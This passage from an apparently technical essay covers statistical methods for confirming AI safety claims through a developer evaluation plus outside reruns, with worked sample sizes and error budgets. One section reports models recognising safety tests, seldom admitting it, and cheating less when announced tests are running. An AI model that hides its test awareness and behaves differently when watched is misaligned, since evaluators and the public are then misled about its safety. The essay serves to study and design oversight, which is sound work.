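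The method is asymmetric because the studies differ in size, not because either tester is considered less trustworthy. If the testers in Case A swap roles, the combined p-value changes only slightly, to 0.00038, and the claim still passes. The recalibrated version also gives weaker protection against a biased developer than weighted Edgington, because it sets a looser cap on the rerun's p-value. That cap is 0.065 for evaluations of equal size and just under 0.05 for replications planned with the usual power.

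An earlier recalibration, the golden version (named after the golden ratio in its formula), is better suited to a biased original study. It lets a borderline original result succeed only if the replication finds an effect at least as large. Results inflated by bias tend to shrink when someone repeats the study, and this requirement penalizes that shrinkage directly. Micheloud and colleagues concede that their own version largely gives up this penalty to control the overall error rate exactly, and conclude that no single criterion can do both.

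Held and colleagues, one of whom invented the sceptical p-value, call it more complicated than Edgington's method and "therefore more difficult to communicate". This matters for sign-off because a developer, journalist or regulator can check p_o + 2p_r on a pocket calculator, but the recalibrated sceptical p-value requires numerical integration.

### What simulations show

In *Replication Success Under Questionable Research Practices*, Freuli, Held and Heyard (2023) simulated biased original studies followed by honest replications. The simulated researchers reported the best of up to ten outcomes, checked their data up to nine times while collecting them, tried extra control variables, or searched for a favourable subgroup. Only significant original studies led to a replication, which was either the same size as the original or large enough for 85% power, assuming the original's estimate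 was correct.

Even mild forms of three of the four practices doubled the rate of false positives in the original studies, while the fourth, adding control variables, did much less harm. False replication successes rose with false positives in the original studies under all five criteria compared, so none removed the bias. The golden sceptical p-value did best when researchers planned the replication around it, because it penalizes effects that shrink in the replication, but it sometimes required unreasonably large replications. The two-trials rule always had a higher overall error rate than the recalibrated sceptical p-value.

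Meta-analysis also appeared to do well, with few errors and high power. Freuli and colleagues attribute this to their decision to replicate only original studies with significant results, so their simulation doesn't support pooling a developer's inflated result with a rerun. They didn't include Edgington's method, but Held and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they planned to compare it with the sceptical p-value under questionable research practices.

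Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, argue that people blame these practices too much. In their analysis, how often findings replicate depends mainly on the base rate, the share of tested claims that are true. Calculations with the two-trials rule partly support them. In the earlier example, nine in ten submitted models are unsafe, and about 1% of those that pass both evaluations are unsafe. If developers report the best of five runs, this share rises to about 3.7%. If only half the submitted models are unsafe, it is 0.4% even with that selection. The base rate matters more than the selection in this example, but an assessor can't change how many unsafe models developers submit and can require developers to disclose their runs.

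### A release that rests on many claims

A developer may make twenty safety claims about one model, each about a different kind of attack. Whether errors accumulate across the claims depends on how the assessor uses the verdicts.

If people rely on each verdict separately, the chance of at least one false sign-off grows with the number of false claims tested. With independent evaluations, it is about 1.2% for twenty false claims, compared with 0.0625% for one. If the developer's harness is weak and all its p-values are near zero, the chance for twenty false claims can be up to 40% under the two-trials rule or weighted Edgington, and up to 51% under the unweighted sum.

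If a model can be released only when all twenty claims pass, the chance of wrongly releasing a model with a false claim is no higher than the chance that the false claim passes. But this requirement also blocks safe models. With 90% power in every evaluation, a safe model passes all twenty claims only 1.5% of the time under the two-trials rule and 3% under Edgington's method.

When each claim is judged separately, the standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of claims. To keep the overall error rate at 0.000625 across all twenty claims, the two-trials threshold must drop from 0.025 to 0.0056, which requires 517 clean answers per claim in each evaluation. Limiting the partial error rate to 2.5% for the whole set requires a stricter threshold of 0.00125 and 666 clean answers.

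Robertson and Jaki divide the second study's allowed error unequally among the claims to maximize the chance of confirming at least one true claim. This suits a company looking for any dose that works, but a release may need every claim confirmed. In one of their reanalyses, a comparison that had passed the first trial got only 6% of the second trial's allowed error, and its adjusted p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.011. An evaluator who needs all the claims to pass should avoid giving the weaker ones too little of the allowed error.

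Researchers who test thousands of claims often instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those accepted. Tran and Leung (2025), in *A Covariate-Adaptive Test for Replicability Across Multiple Studies*, do this for 6,587 genes in three mouse studies. They find that requiring support from every study loses a disproportionate amount of power, and they recover some of it by using the other studies to screen out unpromising genes. A low average share of errors is poor reassurance for safety claims, because a single false one could have serious consequences, whereas a few false entries in a list of genes waste some laboratory time.

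### When the model recognises the test

Weighting the rerun more heavily assumes that the rerun is less biased than the developer's evaluation. This assumption fails if the model can tell when it is being tested and changes its behaviour, because that can bias the outside evaluator's rerun too.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in real use but to none that it recognises as part of a test, and it recognises 80% of the test requests. Both testers will then see a harm rate of about 0.4%. If each tester sends 380 fresh requests, the model passes the two-trials rule with a 1% limit about 5% of the time, compared with less than 1 in 4 million if it recognised none of them. If each sends 2,000, it passes about 79% of the time. No choice of weights for the two p-values corrects this, because the model's recognition of tests makes both too small.

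Recent models notice tests, and some act on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports from Anthropic's figures that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

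We cannot assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation made a large difference, and a wrong description of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. If test awareness makes a safe model look unsafe, the model will tend to fail both the developer's evaluation and the rerun, and the shared bias will lead to a wrong refusal instead of a wrong sign-off.

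An evaluator can check for this problem by running the same requests with and without a line announcing a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this in one environment designed to tempt models into cheating. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor's share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative. A difference like this is a reason to withhold sign-off whatever the p-values are. Finding no difference proves little, because the model may have recognised the test without the announcement or, as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest, may respond only to what it thinks the test is about.

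Asking a model whether it recognizes a test is not a reliable way to find out. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. O'Brien argues that outside evaluators need more time and access to a model's internal activations to detect and neutralize such awareness. An evaluator who can only send requests and read the answers can't rule out this bias, however many answers show no sign of awareness.

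## Sizing the rerun and deciding on a second one

Once the developer has reported p_o, the outside evaluator can work out how small p_r has to be, and from that how many requests to send. p_r must be at most 0.025 under the two-trials rule, 0.0354 − p_o under Edgington's method, and 0.025 − p_o/2 under weighted Edgington. The evaluator may design the rerun to meet these limits, provided the assessor fixed the rule first.

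### From a significance level to a number of requests

With a 1% limit on the harm rate, n clean answers give a p-value of 0.99^n. To reach a level u without a single harmful answer, the evaluator therefore needs

n ≥ ln u / ln 0.99.

| Developer's clean answers | p_o | Rerun, two-trials rule | Rerun, Edgington | Rerun, weighted Edgington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.0268 | impossible | 475 | 444 |
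| 380 | 0.0219 | 368 | 430 | 425 |
| 455 | 0.0103 | 368 | 367 | 391 |
| 600 | 0.0024 | 368 | 340 | 372 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 368 | 333 | 368 |

In Case A, the developer fell eight clean answers short of a pass, so under Edgington's method the outside evaluator must collect 475 clean answers. That is 107 more than the two-trials rule would require if the developer had passed. When the developer's result is very strong, Edgington's method requires at most 35 fewer answers than the two-trials rule, because its significance level for the rerun can't exceed 0.0354.

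Held and colleagues find much the same for outcomes measured as scores. They put the level for the rerun into the standard sample-size formula, which gives the size of the rerun relative to the original study as

(z_u + z_power)² / z_o².

Here z_o is the number of standard errors by which the original result beat the null hypothesis, z_u is the number the rerun needs to reach level u, and z_power is 0.84 for 80% power. Edgington's method needs a rerun up to 10.6% smaller than the two-trials rule does at 80% power, and up to 9.2% smaller at 90%. This advantage disappears once p_o exceeds about 0.01, and at p_o = 0.025 the method needs a rerun 27% larger. The weighted version always needs a larger rerun than the two-trials rule.

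A difference of a few per cent in sample size matters more when each observation is a person. Suppose a developer compares 100 novices who use its model with 100 who don't, and an advantage of 5 points for the users on a laboratory-planning test would be too much. The developer finds no difference, with a standard error of 2, so z_o is 2.5 and p_o is 0.006. For 80% power, the rerun needs 126 novices per group under the two-trials rule, 120 under Edgington's method and 131 under the weighted version.

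The formula optimistically assumes that the developer's estimate is exactly right. Held and colleagues note that some replication projects reduce the original estimate by 25% or even 50% before planning. The assumption is useless after a clean result, one with no harmful answers, because the estimated harm rate is then zero and a model with that rate would be certain to pass under every design in the table.

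### Safe models often fail a test that allows no harmful answers

A model with a true harm rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, has a 39% chance (0.998^475) of giving 475 clean answers in a row. It would therefore usually fail the rerun, even though most people would call it safe enough.

*Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) describes a test plan by the number of items tested and the number of failures allowed. Reliability engineers use the term "producer's risk" for the chance that a good product fails the test. A limit on the p-value does not control this risk.

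Allowing some failures in a larger test can lower the producer's risk, which is the chance that a good product fails the test. Falk and Meeker (2023) show this for artificial heart valves in *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning*. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that at least 90% of components survive, a manufacturer can test 29 and allow no fractures, or test 46 and allow one. If 99% of components actually survive, the first plan succeeds 75% of the time and the second 92%.

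The next table applies the same calculation to a rerun that follows the developer's 360 clean answers. Every plan meets Edgington's level of 0.0085.

| Harmful answers allowed | Requests | Chance of passing at a 0.1% harm rate | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 62% | 39% | 9% |
| 1 | 680 | 85% | 61% | 15% |
| 2 | 858 | 94% | 75% | 20% |
| 3 | 1,023 | 98% | 85% | 25% |

To give a model with a harm rate of 0.2% at least an 80% chance of passing, the evaluator has to send 1,023 requests and allow three harmful answers. If the true rate is 0.1%, 680 requests are enough. The developer's result is little help in choosing between these rates, since a model with a harm rate of 0.2% gives 360 clean answers about half the time and one with a rate of 0.1% does so about 70% of the time. Evaluators with enough access should plan for the higher rate. None of these plans does much to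 help a model pass if its harm rate is half the limit.

The evaluator in Case A sent 600 requests, which was a poor choice. At the 0.0085 level, a rerun of 600 requests fails on a single harmful answer, just as a rerun of 475 does, so the last 125 requests only gave a safe model more chances to fail. A model with a true harm rate of 0.2% would have passed 30% of the time, compared with 39% if the evaluator had stopped at 475.

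These plans need considerably fewer requests when the developer's result is strong. If the developer found no harmful answers in 1,000, an evaluator using Edgington's method can send 675 requests and allow two harmful answers, and a model with a harm rate of 0.2% passes 85% of the time. The two-trials rule and weighted Edgington need 720 requests to allow two harmful answers, and the same model passes 82% of the time. To reach 80% power under Edgington's method, the outside evaluator therefore needs about 350 more requests after a borderline developer result than after a strong one.

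### When a trial is not a single request

All these numbers hold only if each request is one trial, which is not true of every test. The auditing tool that Souly and colleagues used can roll a conversation back and try another approach, often after the model has refused or recognised the test, so one scenario may contain several conversations. They therefore report three figures: the outcome of the last conversation, whether the behaviour occurred in any of them, and the average over all of them.

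With skilled attackers, the rerun can need very few trials. Kaur gives a hypothetical campaign with assumed success rates of 90% against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. If the campaign would succeed at least 90% of the time against every unsafe model, one failed campaign gives a p-value of 0.1, two give 0.01 and three give 0.001. After the developer's result in Case A, two failed campaigns would satisfy weighted Edgington, which requires a p-value of at most 0.0116, and three would satisfy the unweighted version. An acceptable model would withstand all three campaigns 73% of the time.

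An upper limit on the success rate of a single attempt can also be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what a clean result shows about a whole campaign when the task has several steps. They consider evaluations that start an agent from a prepared state at each milestone of a dangerous task and record whether it reaches the next one.

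The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten of its trials at each. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in a campaign of up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds only for campaigns of up to 10 attempts. When the risk is small, keeping the same bound for a campaign twice as long requires about 19% more trials if failures send the agent back to the beginning, and about twice as many if it keeps its progress.

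The number of clean trials needed is proportional to ln(1/u) here too, so moving from a level of 0.025 to 0.0085 raises it by about 29%, from 40 to 52. The bound also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the audit does not test this assumption.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

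An evaluator can also plan from the start to continue until the evidence is strong enough, instead of choosing between 475 and 1,023 requests. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for detecting when an AI agent has got worse, uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the tester calculates how much more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when this ratio crosses an upper or a lower boundary. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average. In the paper's example, a test of fixed size needs about 109 trials to distinguish an agent that passes 90% of its tasks from one that passes 80%. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test needs about 54 on average if the true rate is 90%.

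For sign-off, the evaluator has to reverse the set-up. The null hypothesis in *AgentAssay* is that the agent is still good enough, and the example allows a 10% chance of missing a decline. In Case A, a version with the null hypothesis the right way round would compare a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.2%:

1. The evaluator starts with a score of 1.
2. After each clean answer, the evaluator multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008. After each harmful answer, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.
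3. The rerun passes if the score reaches 1/0.0085, or about 117.

For a model exactly at the limit, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. The chance that the score ever reaches 117 is at most 1 in 117. If every answer is clean, the rerun passes after 593 requests, and each harmful answer adds about 200 requests. For a model with a true harm rate of 0.2%, the rerun takes about 990 requests on average.

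That is close to the 1,023 requests of the fixed plan, which 15% of such models fail. Without a cap on the number of requests, almost all of them would eventually pass the sequential test. An evaluator who runs out of time can also stop early and report no pass, without raising the chance of a false pass. The drawback is that a perfectly clean rerun takes 593 requests instead of 475.

### When a second rerun can count

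Suppose the developer again reports 360 clean answers, but the outside evaluator has time to collect only 400 answers, all clean. Then p_r is 0.018 and the sum is 0.0448, above the limit of 0.0354. The natural next step is to ask another evaluator for a second rerun.

Edgington's method extends to three evaluations. Three independent p-values add up to at most b with probability b³/6, the volume of the corner of a cube. Setting this equal to 0.000625 gives a limit of 0.155. Held rounds it to 0.16, which is slightly too generous if used as the exact limit, because it gives an error rate of 1 in 1,465 instead of 1 in 1,600.

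The higher limit applies to the sum of all three p-values, but one of them could account for nearly all of it. An evaluator with 186 clean answers has a p-value just below 0.155, so the claim could pass if the other two p-values were close to zero. Held simulated three drug trials, one in which the drug had no effect and two with 90% power. Edgington's method wrongly declared success 11.1% of the time, compared with 6.9% for a rule that requires each p-value to be at most 0.085 and 46.8% for a rule that requires two of the three to be at most 0.0145.

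The AI equivalent is a model that looks safe in two weak harnesses and is unsafe in a strong one. An assessor who worries about this can also require that no single p-value exceed 0.0354. This can only lower the error rate, but it also makes true claims fail more often.

Held and colleagues mention the simpler option of combining the reruns into one p-value and then applying the rule for two evaluations. Two outside evaluators who planned to merge their answers would need 475 clean ones between them after the developer's 360. The limit on all the outside evidence then stays at 0.0085. Merging works well if the evaluators use the same harness and differ only in how much time they have. Otherwise, one evaluator's long clean record could hide the other's bad result.

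### Dividing the error budget between two looks

Three evaluations of every claim would be wasteful because two are often enough. Held therefore also describes a staged version that can accept the claim after the first rerun. This version divides the overall error rate of 0.000625 between the decision after the first rerun and the decision after the second.

Suppose the assessor allots half of the overall type I error rate of 0.000625 to the first look. The limit for p_o + p_r is then 0.025, because 0.025²/2 is half of 0.000625. If the sum is above this limit but below 0.13, the limit Held and colleagues give for the sum of all three p-values, the project continues. In the example, the sum is 0.0448, so a second outside evaluator runs the test at a level of 0.13 − 0.0448, or about 0.085. This takes 246 clean answers.

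The unrounded limit is 0.1277, which lowers the level to 0.083 and raises the number to 248. It comes from the equation

b³/6 − b · b₂²/2 + b₂³/3 = remaining budget,

where b₂ is the limit at the first look and b the limit at the second. The left side is the chance that a model at the limit in every evaluation misses the first limit and then meets the second.

With 248 requests, a model with a harm rate of 0.2% passes the second rerun 61% of the time. If the evaluator sends 411 requests and allows one harmful answer, the model passes 80% of the time.

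The next table compares four plans. Case A has a sum of 0.0292 after its 600-request rerun, and the short rerun of 400 requests gives 0.0448.

| Plan | Limit after one rerun | Limit after two | Case A | Short rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rerun only | 0.0354 | none | Accept | Refuse |
| 72% of the budget at the first look | 0.030 | 0.109 | Accept | 274 more clean answers |
| 50% at the first look | 0.025 | 0.128 | 231 more clean answers | 248 more clean answers |
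| Two reruns in every case | none | 0.155 | 207 more clean answers | 220 more clean answers |

Keeping the option of a second rerun makes it harder to pass after the first. Under the 50% plan, Case A no longer passes after one rerun. The developer's p_o of 0.0268 already exceeds 0.025, so no first rerun result could have led to a pass at that stage. Held notes that after a first result like this, the other two studies can start immediately, even in parallel. Under the 72% plan, which is Held's own example, Case A still passes after one rerun, so this plan seems the better choice if an assessor expects near misses. In Held's simulations, the staged versions needed at most about 2.2 studies on average.

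The second rerun is also fairly easy to pass. At a level of 0.083, a model exactly at the limit in that rerun passes it up to 8.3% of the time, more than twice the 3.5% cap when only one rerun is planned. If the rule also required every p-value to be at most 0.0354, the second evaluator would need 333 clean answers instead of 248.

#### The plan has to exist before the results

Each row of the table has an overall error rate of about 1 in 1,600 only if the assessor chooses that row in advance. An assessor who waits for the results and then picks whichever row leads to acceptance has an error rate of 0.00117, or about 1 in 860. The error rate is the same for an assessor who first applies the limit of 0.0354, refuses the claim, and then agrees to a second rerun with a limit of 0.155.

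The assessor's standing policy therefore has to specify the stages as well as the rule. It could, for example, require the 72% plan for every developer. If the policy allows only one rerun and the sum is 0.0448, the assessor has to refuse the claim. The developer can then start again with a new evaluation that doesn't count the old answers, but each new start gives an unsafe model another chance to pass, so the policy should limit the number of new starts too.

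### Audits that can stop at any time

The methods so far test a fixed claim on a fixed kind of request. Many auditors instead try a few cases, follow up whatever looks weak, and stop when they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets them do this and still limits the chance of a false conclusion.

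The audit tests two opposed null hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. A failure mode is a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of the total (5% in the paper's experiments) and on which the model scores below a threshold. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within m observations and keep drawing from failing groups after that. Rejecting the first means the audit has found a failure, and rejecting the second means the model has passed this particular audit.

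For each hypothesis, the auditor keeps a running score (an e-process) like the one in the sequential rerun. The score stays valid whichever cases the auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops. The auditor rejects a hypothesis when its score reaches 1/α, which limits the chance of a false rejection to α. The experiments use a 5% level, so the threshold is 20.

An auditor can find a failure quickly. Suppose the threshold is 85% correct and the auditor bets that the model is right only half the time on some group of questions. Each wrong answer multiplies the score by 0.5/0.15, or 3.3, so three wrong answers in a row are enough to show a failure. Confirming a pass takes longer, because no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting the auditor's hypothesis before m observations.

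Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 448 science questions, with simulated failures in chemistry and a cap of 250 observations. An auditor told in advance where the failures were could finish in 15 to 25 observations. They also audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor wasn't given the categories, but it concentrated its sampling on those with low agreement. With a cap of 400 observations, it found the failure more often than auditors with a fixed sampling scheme.

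These sample sizes are far below 475 mainly because thresholds of 83% and 85% are much less strict than a 1% limit on harm. To pass a model against a 1% limit at the 5% level, even an auditor who bets that the model never gives a harmful answer needs 299 harmless answers after the first m observations. An ordinary test at the same level also requires 299, so being able to stop at any time doesn't make rare harms easier to rule out.

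A pass also shows only that one auditor's search failed to find a bad group, which is different from a replication. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole model only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists, and only as the budget grows without limit. In their simulations, auditors with fixed sampling schemes often passed models that did have a failure mode. Better auditors needed many more observations to pass a sound model, because they kept steering towards its weakest answers.

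An assessor can't add the result of an adaptive audit to p_o, because the developer's p-value concerns the average harm rate over a stated kind of request, while the audit's result concerns what one auditor could find. Both results can be correct even when they seem to disagree. If requests in one language make up 5% of the total, and a model gives harmful answers to 10% of those and to none of the others, its average harm rate is 0.5%. It could pass the developer's evaluation and the rerun at a 1% limit, and an adaptive audit of groups of that size could still find the failure. An evaluator with time for both a rerun and an audit should keep the audit's answers out of p_r, and the assessor should treat a failure the audit finds as a reason to withhold sign-off, whatever the sum of the p-values.
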